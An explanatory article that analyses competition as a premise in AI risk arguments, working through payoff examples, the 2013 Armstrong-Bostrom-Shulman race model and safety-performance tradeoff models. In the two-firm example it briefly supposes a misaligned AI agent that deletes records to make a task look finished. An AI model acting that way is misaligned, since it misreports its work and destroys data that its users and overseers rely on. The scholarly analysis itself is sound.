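# Competition as a premise in AI risk arguments and AI race models

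## What the competition premise says

The competition premise is the assumption that rivalry between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) makes them deploy it earlier or less safely than they otherwise would. To deploy a system is to put it into use, whether by selling it to customers or by using it inside the company. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, researchers and money. Many people who warn about advanced AI rely on the premise when they argue that this rivalry makes the technology more dangerous. They argue that a developer who would like another month of safety testing may skip it because a competitor would release first.

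Competition is seldom the only source of danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes competitive pressure as a risk amplifier, something that makes other risks more likely and more severe. One of those risks is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when everyone involved means well. Competition gives developers a reason to deploy such a system before anyone has found the fault, or after someone has found it but failed to persuade the others to wait.

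People hold the premise in three forms of increasing strength. The weak form, the pressure claim, is that rivalry gives developers a reason to cut safety. The middle form, the no-choice claim, is that rivalry makes holding back too damaging to be a realistic option for any developer. The strong form, the fixed-structure claim, is that nobody can change the number of rivals or their payoffs in time to matter. A payoff is what a rival gains or loses from an outcome, as that rival values it.

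The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to an official statement of the premise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under the heading "Competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs", they write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed". Their example is a company that delays a release for extra testing and so risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. They add that governments may face a similar trade-off, particularly governments that think other countries are not adopting comparable safety measures.

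This is a hedged version of the pressure claim. The heading is unqualified, but the sentence under it says "may", and the passage does not claim that a careful firm must give way. Bengio and colleagues also treat rivalry as one problem among several. Others are that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them, and that it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with such harms.

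### Two firms and a month of testing

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how these problems are related. Two firms are about to deploy similar AI agents, and each must decide whether to skip the last month of testing.

| What the firms do | Payoffs without damages | Payoffs with expected damages of 3 per skipper |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 6 each | 6 each |
| One skips, the other tests | 8 for the skipper, 3 for the tester | 5 for the skipper, 3 for the tester |
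| Both skip | 4 each | 1 each |

Start with the column without damages. If the rival tests, a firm gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. Skipping is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms skip and end up with 4 each, although 6 each was available. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both firms would rather be in the top row, and neither can get there alone. (Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Whether real AI development has the same pattern is disputed.)

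So far the table includes only the firms' payoffs. Suppose an untested agent has a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned in a way that the extra month of testing would have caught, such as deleting records to make a task look finished. Suppose also that the misalignment would do 30 in damage to people who never bought the product. The expected harm is then 3 for each firm that skips the testing. This harm is an externality, because it falls on people other than the firm that causes it. As long as the victims bear it, the firms' payoffs don't change.

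Now suppose the courts charge each firm that skips testing for the expected harm of 3. Economists call this internalising the harm, because the firm that causes it bears its cost. If the rival tests, skipping now brings 5 and testing 6. If the rival skips, skipping brings 1 and testing 3. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The two firms still compete for the same customers, and skipping still gets a firm to market a month sooner, but that head start is worth less than the damages.

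A firm gains 2 by skipping if its rival tests and 1 if its rival skips. Any charge for skipping above 2 therefore leads both firms to test, and any charge below 1 leaves both skipping. At a charge of 1.5, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so in equilibrium one tests and the other skips.

The result also depends on which firms the courts can reach. If the second firm is in a country where nobody charges damages, it skips testing whatever the first firm does. The first firm, which does face damages, gets 3 if it tests and 1 if it skips, so it tests, and its rival gets 8. Expected harm falls from 6 to 3, but the firm that skipped testing wins the market. American politicians who oppose AI regulation by pointing to China have roughly this case in mind, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce the harm through one country's laws.

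### Why pressure does not establish the stronger claims

In the column without damages, the pressure claim is true because each firm has a reason to skip testing. The no-choice claim is still false, since a firm that tests while its rival skips gets 3 instead of 4, and it survives that loss. Because payoffs include whatever the player values, an owner who minded the harm to outsiders by more than 2, on these numbers, would test in any case.

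The no-choice claim requires showing that a firm that tests alone faces something like ruin. That takes separate evidence about how fast customers leave a firm that is a month late and how long its investors will wait. Even if the evidence showed that the lone tester's payoff was 0 rather than 3, the fixed-structure claim would not follow, because a charge above 4 for skipping the test would again make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. A merger would also work, because a single owner of both firms would get a total of 12 from testing both products but only 8 from testing one or neither. The fixed-structure claim requires showing that no court, legislature, merger or agreement can change these incentives before the dangerous systems arrive. That is a claim about politics and timing, and a firm's incentives to skip a test are hardly evidence for it.

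Published statements of the premise fall at different points on this scale. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe competitive environments that "compel actors to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs", which is the language of the no-choice claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes only the pressure claim, that competition can push developers to accept risks they would rather avoid. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

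Experts can strongly hold the pressure claim and still think the structure can change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. The same set of comments includes a proposal that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. The mutual would set minimum standards and support joint safety research. This proposal would make no sense to someone who believed the fixed-structure claim, because it relies on changing the payoffs.

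Laboratory evidence has a similar limit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that people who fall behind in a simulated race turn to unsafe development. This supports the pressure claim. But the experimenters set the rules, so the result cannot show whether companies and governments can change the rules of their own race.

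### Who says the premise goes unexamined

Several writers have accused AI safety thinkers, or people associated with them, of taking competition for granted, but they do not all mean the same thing.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought the AI resembled a tech startup, which also pursues growth without regard for consequences and with hardly any outside control. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), he wrote, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He suspected that technologists prefer the question of how to make such an AI friendly because it is "simply more fun to think about than the problem of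 industry regulation".

The Slate Star Codex blog reply *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that capitalism resembles a machine with a single goal, but treats it as one case of a wider pattern in which evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, politics for electability and capitalism for money. If that is right, such a machine would be worrying under any economic system.

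Chiang accuses technologists of treating an unregulated market as a fact of nature. If this charge bears on the competition premise at all, it bears on the fixed-structure claim. He does not discuss laboratories that cut safety work to beat each other, and he fears the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon, which is close to the opposite of too much rivalry. His essay is therefore weak support for the view that race arguments rest on an unexamined premise, though it is fair to ask whether any particular author neglects regulation.

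In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the framing of AI development as a race. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since industry groups were competing for a limited pool of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitions to lead. They listed corner-cutting on safety among the possible results of this competition, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

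Whether framing can have much effect depends on the payoffs. In the example without damages, a firm skips testing whatever it believes about its rival, so a change of rhetoric alone would achieve nothing. But if each firm that skips pays 3 in damages in the version where a lone tester is ruined and gets 0, each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. A widely repeated story that everyone is racing could then be enough to start the race.

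Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the US-China race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. He is quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote. Much of the article concerns companies that invoke China to win contracts or fend off regulation, but it also names people and groups closer to AI safety among those who promoted the idea: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks (and the main funder of Transformer itself). As counter-evidence, the article cites China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which contains no reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

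Two American law professors went furthest. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published by Lawfare in May, dispute that the contest with China is a race at all. They argue that:

- it has no finish line, because military AI capabilities go on accumulating without any fixed endpoint;
- knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often pulls competitors along. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later;
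- AI products show few network effects, the tendency of a product to gain value as more people use it, which would let a first mover keep the market.

In the example, Arbel and Tokson would say that the lone skipper's payoff of 8 is too high. If rivals catch up within months, getting ahead might be worth less than 6, and testing would then be the better reply to a rival who tests. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last, as in advanced chip-making equipment, and that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies can build durable advantages. Their argument would also fail if an AI improved itself at an exponential rate, though they doubt that returns would grow that way. They do not dwell on the fact that leaks, while shrinking the prize, also keep more competitors within reach of the front.

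They direct their criticism at American policymakers, and quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They do not dispute the pressure claim. Their greatest concern about the race framing is that it undermines safety, because races reward speed, but they expect "normal competitive pressures" to continue without it. They reject the idea that the payoffs are as lopsided and as permanent as the word "race" implies.

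### Three questions to put to an argument

The charge that competition is an unexamined premise is too general to settle for every argument at once. It is better to examine each argument separately, asking whether its author states and defends the premise, and what happens to the conclusion if the number of rivals or their payoffs change.

OpenAI's Charter passes only the first of these. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between AI companies, quotes the company's concern about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The line states the concern openly but contains no argument for it.

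*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses an argument from the economics of patent races to explain how competition can reduce spending on responsible development. A company will fund responsible development only up to the point where the money would earn more elsewhere. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that expects to slip in the ranking has an incentive to cut this spending to recover its place. The paper also notes that the best strategy may depend on the competitive environment. In some models a monopolist outspends its rivals to keep them out, and in others the companies that are behind invest to catch up.

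The third question needs a model that separates rivalry from other reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting (a benefit today is worth more than the same benefit later), the externality from a shared risk of disaster, and a part that comes from the contest itself. Only the contest part necessarily disappears when there are no rivals, because a lone developer could still be impatient and could still leave the public to bear most of the harm from a disaster.

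## The 2013 race model and its formulas

In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It uses a small race model, a mathematical game in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first, to study how careful teams competing to build the first AI would be if caution slowed them down. Papers on later race models still cite the report, usually in the version published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. The model is useful for checking how much its results depend on the competition premise, because the number of rivals and the strength of their rivalry can both be varied.

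Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing first matters a great deal, and that a team that skimps on precautions makes a disaster more likely. They cite other authors for the danger and do not argue for it themselves.

### How the race works

In the model, n teams race to build AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

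Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and picks a safety level of 0.8, so it scores 0.1. A rival with a capability of 0.6 picks a safety level of 0.3, scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, and the losing team's precautions do not reduce it.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.5 a team would be indifferent between a rival's certain success and a coin toss between its own success and a disaster. How extreme that attitude is depends on how bad the disaster would be. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the disaster as existential, but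 note that the model also works for one from which society recovers.

The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. At µ = 1, this lets the weakest possible team match the strongest, while at µ = 4 it closes only a quarter of the gap.

### When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

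All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all pick the same safety level s. Suppose they do, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. With equal safety, each team wins with probability 1/n. The cut changes the result only if the team was the runner-up and less than ε behind. The gap between the top two is that small with probability of about nε/µ, and the team is the runner-up with probability 1/n. Multiplying the two gives an extra chance of winning of ε/µ, however many teams there are.
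2. Winning is worth s on average, because the prize survives with probability s. A rival's win at the same safety level is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/µ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway. In that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, and the expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

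If µ/(en) comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The race usually stops short of zero safety because the gain in step 2 contains s and the loss in step 3 does not. When all teams are careful, the prize is likely to survive, so overtaking a rival is worth a lot. As teams cut safety, the prize becomes less likely to survive, so they have less reason to cut further. The number of teams affects the loss in step 3, because a team with many rivals would seldom have won anyway and so seldom loses the prize through its own carelessness.

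When µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such an equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. In the two-team case at e = 1, for example, a team facing a fully careful rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.70, the next reply is about 0.62, and the cuts get smaller as both teams approach 0.5. At that level, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed fully careful.

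(The formulas hold for two or more teams. A lone team has nobody to overtake and chooses full safety, whatever one gets by putting n = 1 into the equation.)

### What teams do with more information

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. The same balance of gain and loss gives s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. The weakest teams cut safety the most. A team with a very low x wins only if all its rivals are weak too, so it would rarely win anyway and has little to lose by being careless. With two teams at µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula is s = x/2. The strongest possible team picks 0.5, as every team did when none knew its own capability, and all other teams pick less. The risk is therefore 67%, up from 50% in the earlier case.

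If every team knows every capability, the best team's lead over the second best, Δ, is what matters. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's level is s, winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its own safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. A leader who is 0.2 ahead at e = 1 therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster.

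The overall risk is the average risk across all the capabilities that could be randomly assigned. In the table, k = e(n − 1) + 1.

| What each team knows | Risk when µ is low | Risk when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), for µ below en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), for µ below k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ below e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

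With numbers put in, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Every capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 4, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
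| µ = 4, e = 0.5, five teams | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the setting. When teams know only their own, risk is high only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows. When capabilities are public, risk is high if the top two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge at µ = 4, but safer at µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

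Armstrong and colleagues call the overall pattern an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge. They don't expect anyone to have much control over what teams know. Where there is a choice, they would encourage sharing when capability and enmity are both low, and secrecy when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

In a LessWrong thread titled *A model of AI development*, an early reader was glad to have something to cite when people complained that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety) was too secretive. The model only partly supports such a policy. Hiding results from rivals moves a race from the last column of the table to the middle one, which lowers the risk in the two rows with µ = 4, raises it in the two with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, and leaves it unchanged in the other two. The large reductions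 are in the column where a team does not know its own capability, and keeping secrets from rivals doesn't create that condition.

Later models cast further doubt on the information result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. Their model has two states instead of n teams, and a higher score only improves the odds of winning, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead helps. When decisiveness is unlimited, their formula for public information becomes Δ/e. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly settle the race, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the danger from states that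 learn they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States revived a delayed satellite project and put a satellite in orbit four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet capabilities were secret and Khrushchev boasted about them. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. The missile case shows how secrecy can speed up a race, but it fits the model only loosely, because states in the model may be ignorant but are never deceived, and building a bigger arsenal is not the same as skipping a safety test.

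Teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they can use information to decide how hard to race but can't respond to what a rival does next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like, and found that hidden capabilities make pacing (developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up) harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to speed up. Similarly, labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* slow down if they all publish their findings at once, since none can then get ahead. Because the 2013 result depends on teams being unable to react to each other, it is a weak argument against making AI companies disclose what they have built.

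### When extra teams make the race safer

Adding teams never lowers the risk if no team knows any capabilities or if every team knows all of them, but it can if each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk then falls from about 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

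Even in this exception, adding teams lowers the risk only up to a point. Each new team makes the others less careful by raising k, the capability below which a team starts to cut safety. k is 1.5 with two teams, 3 with five, and 4 with seven, at which point practically every team is cutting safety. The risk is lowest with four teams, at 3.1%, then rises to 6.4% with six and 12.5% with seven. As long as there is any enmity, enough extra teams will push the risk towards 100%. Anyone using the exception to argue for more competitors would need to know µ, e and the current number of teams fairly precisely.

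### What the model holds fixed

Changing n, e and µ gives a wide range of results. Other features stay the same throughout:

- There is one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. (When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, the race became more dangerous.)
- A disaster costs every team the same, and harm to anyone outside the race does not count.
- Safety always costs speed, one unit of score for each unit of safety.
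- Every team must race. None can stay out or wait.
- There are no customers who might refuse to buy from a careless team.
- There are no courts or regulators.

The model also leaves out error, so no team, with or without competitors, can mistakenly believe that its misaligned system is safe. Every team knows exactly how safe it is, and a team that chooses s = 1 cannot have an accident. At e = 0, where no team cares who wins, it is an equilibrium for every team to choose full safety, and the risk is zero. A lone team is also perfectly safe. All the danger in the model therefore comes from rivalry, but this follows from how Armstrong and colleagues built it and is not evidence about the real world.

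Low enmity also reduces risk less than the zero risk at e = 0 suggests. If teams know only their own capability, the risk does not approach zero as e shrinks. With two teams at µ = 1, it approaches 33%. Even a team that hardly minds a rival winning still wants to prevent a rival from causing a disaster. The weakest teams cut their safety most, slightly stronger teams cut theirs to keep the careless ones from winning, and so on up the scale. All teams can stay at full safety only at exactly e = 0, where none has a reason to make the first cut.

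Commenters in the LessWrong thread noticed several of these gaps. One worried less about teams that knowingly skimp on precautions than about companies that do not understand which precautions they need, or that wrongly believe a separate safety team has the risk under control. Another wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's choices would reveal something about how it judged the risks. A third objected that privacy breaches and accidents damage a company's reputation, and that a model which counts the savings from skimping but not this damage is one-sided. This commenter argued that "choosing which parameters to model allows you to control the outcome you get". Someone replied that a ruthless organisation can also protect its reputation by hiding its accidents, as the Soviet government tried to do for three days after Chernobyl.

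The missing regulator came up as well. A commenter imagined an authority with which all AI research would have to be registered and through which all communication between teams would have to pass. The idea was to keep the teams in the ignorant condition, where the risk can be zero. Since that condition also requires teams not to know their own capability, such an authority would not be enough. (The question got a race model of its own in *To regulate or not* (2019). Careless developers there move faster than careful ones, but in the basic version they alone bear the risk they create.)

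A penalty would change the result more directly. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk at µ = 1 and e = 1 is 50%. Suppose a court could fine the winner after a disaster, lowering its payoff from 0 to −1. If both teams are fully careful, a team that cuts its safety by ε still gains an extra chance ε of winning a prize worth 1. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut adds a chance ε of falling from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. The expected gain and loss are both ε, so neither team cuts safety and the risk is zero. With five teams, the fine would have to be four times as large. A fine doesn't help if the disaster leaves no court to impose it or no company to pay it, which is the kind of disaster many readers of the 2013 report had in mind.

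### What Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would change

Armstrong and colleagues consider how each quantity in their model could be changed. They think µ depends mostly on the technology, but suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. To lower enmity, they propose building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. They add that better coordination might allow agreements that take the teams out of the Nash equilibrium. They also advise encouraging groups to merge to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

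When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends only on the ratio µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Merging four teams into two therefore reduces the risk as much as halving enmity or doubling µ. Bova and colleagues later showed that a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits works like a reduction in enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues treat the number of rivals and their payoffs as variables, calculate the effects of changing them, and recommend such changes. They also hope the model will be useful for "planning and regulating" AI development. "Unexamined" is therefore a poor description of their work, at least with respect to the claim that they treat the structure of competition as fixed.

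The 2013 model also does not need the no-choice claim, which says that holding back would be ruinous for any developer. Whether that claim is true in the model depends on enmity (e), because holding back is ruinous only if losing is. Suppose there are five teams at µ = 1 that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. At e = 0.5, each team expects a payoff of 0.24 in equilibrium. A team that insists on full safety while the others cut it will almost never win, but it still gets about 0.20, because it places some value on a rival's success. At e = 1, the equilibrium payoff is only 0.04, and the lone careful team gets practically nothing.

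The charge is stronger against the weak form, the pressure claim. In the model, rivalry gives teams a reason to cut safety because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI is a great prize and that precautions always cost speed. They state the first assumption in the paper's abstract but don't defend it, and they don't discuss whether the second is true. They list refinements they left out for simplicity, such as fuzzy knowledge of capabilities, enmity that differs between teams and a race that unfolds over time, but customers and courts are not among them. They also give no estimate of e or µ for any actual group of developers, and without one the formulas can't be used to tell whether a particular race is nearer to the 0% or the 80%.

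## Does safety cost speed?

Like the 2013 race model, later race models assume that precautions slow a developer down. The broader assumption that effort spent on safety reduces speed or capability is called the safety-performance tradeoff. It applies to developers who already make the best use of their knowledge and resources, and so can make a system safer only by making it weaker or releasing it later. A less efficient developer can improve safety and performance at once, so one example of safety work that also improved a product doesn't refute the assumption.

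The pressure claim depends on a tradeoff between safety and speed. If the safest system were also the quickest to build, a developer in a hurry would build it, even with many rivals.

### Three forms of the tradeoff

The 2013 model subtracts safety from capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) instead describes the tradeoff as a decision about how to divide resources between performance and safety. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, those resources are a fixed pool for the whole industry. In a third form of the tradeoff, developers learn more about a technology as time passes, so waiting makes them safer but delays them.

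The three forms give different answers for a developer with no rivals:

- With subtraction, it chooses full safety and runs no risk.
- With a fixed budget, it spends everything on safety but may still be unsafe, because the money may not buy enough. A budget that buys nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster leaves a risk of 10%.
- With waiting, it holds back until it fully understands the technology, provided that it is patient and that such a point exists.

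All these answers assume that performance is valuable only for beating a rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager acknowledge in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that one of their main results would not strictly hold if developers valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A real monopolist would want a product to sell and would probably accept some risk to get it.

### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

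The safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model describes what happens after researchers find a better safety technique. The political scientist Robert Trager developed it with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) introduced an interactive version, which Trager built with a group called Modeling Cooperation. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before.

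The answer is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks once an activity becomes safer. The announcement explains it with graphs, and *Notes on risk compensation* gives a formula that quantifies it. In the paper's main example, a system with capability C avoids disaster with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the strength of the safety technique. Doubling S therefore lets a developer double C at the same risk.

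Suppose two firms are racing. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A firm values a safe win at 1 and everything else at 0.

1. When the firms are level, raising C by 1% raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% of its current value. It also lowers the chance that the prize survives, by C/S per cent.
2. The gain and the loss are equal when C is half of S. The risk of disaster is then 39%.
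3. A new technique doubles S. If both firms stood still, the risk would fall to 22%.
4. Another 1% of capability now costs only 0.25% of the chance of survival and still brings 0.5% more chance of winning. Both firms therefore push on until C has doubled too, and the risk is 39% again.

The technique works and both firms use it, but the public is no safer. Neither firm has even gained on the other.

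The public does benefit if the firms can't go any faster. Modeling Cooperation use the term "performance boundary" for the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If both firms in the example were already at that boundary, the new technique would cut the risk to 22% and the risk would stay there. Modeling Cooperation conclude that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can, while more careful companies still have room to speed up.

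A better safety technique can raise the risk above its starting level only if it leads someone to deploy who would otherwise have held back. *Notes on risk compensation* shows how this can happen with a single lab and no rival. Suppose the lab values life without the new system at 1, a safe system of capability C at C + 1, and a disaster at 0. Its best choice is C = S − 1 if S is greater than 1, and not to deploy otherwise. The table gives the risk of disaster for this lab and for the two racing firms.

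| Strength of the technique (S) | Two rivals | Lone lab | Lone lab limited to C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 39% | 58% | 31% |
| 16 | 39% | 61% | 17% |

Aviation followed the pattern in the last column. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly.

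Modeling Cooperation considers such a rise highly unlikely for AI in practice. In the SPT model, it requires a technique that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. *Notes on risk compensation* leaves open how large the effect is for AI. The lone lab in the table turns a safety gain into capability even without a competitor, so merging all developers into one would not be enough to prevent this. A legal limit on what the lab may deploy could prevent it, since it would work like the limit in the last column.

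### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues study the price of computing power, which governments and cloud companies can influence. In their model, a developer buys as much computing power as it likes and uses some of it for performance (Xp) and the rest for safety (Xs):

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with more computing power. θ represents the tradeoff, measuring how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 0, higher performance doesn't reduce safety, and if θ is negative, it improves safety.

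If two identical developers pay the same price, a higher price makes them safer only when θ exceeds α/β. Suppose a lower price leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding disaster then change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 74%. With θ = 0.5, it rises to 83%. In this model, cheaper computing power therefore raises the risk only if growing capability makes systems unsafe faster than extra safety spending can compensate. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety grows with computing power along the same kind of curve as performance, but note that there is far less research on safety.

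They also consider giving one developer a discount. A large enough discount brings the risk arbitrarily close to zero, because the other developer can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. But a small discount can do harm, because the developer that falls behind may cut safety to catch up.

Even helping the more careful developer can backfire. If that developer is more careful because it cares more about avoiding disaster, subsidising it pushes its rival to cut more corners. Subsidising the less careful developer can be better, because that developer then has less reason to cut corners, and the careful one sacrifices less safety to keep up than its rival would. If the developers instead differ in how hard they think safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is harder when its rival thinks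 it is trivially easy. There is no general rule when their beliefs are closer.

Jensen and colleagues found these results by checking many combinations of values on a computer, not by proof, and the developers in their model can't enter or leave the race. In a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen plays down price changes as a way to improve safety and prefers discounts for developers who pass a safety audit. Such discounts would directly change the payoff from safety work.

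The idea that a bigger lead makes a developer more careful also appears in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research. It describes a developer that shares safety researchers' worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. If extra progress brings diminishing returns, the developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

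### Deploying before learning

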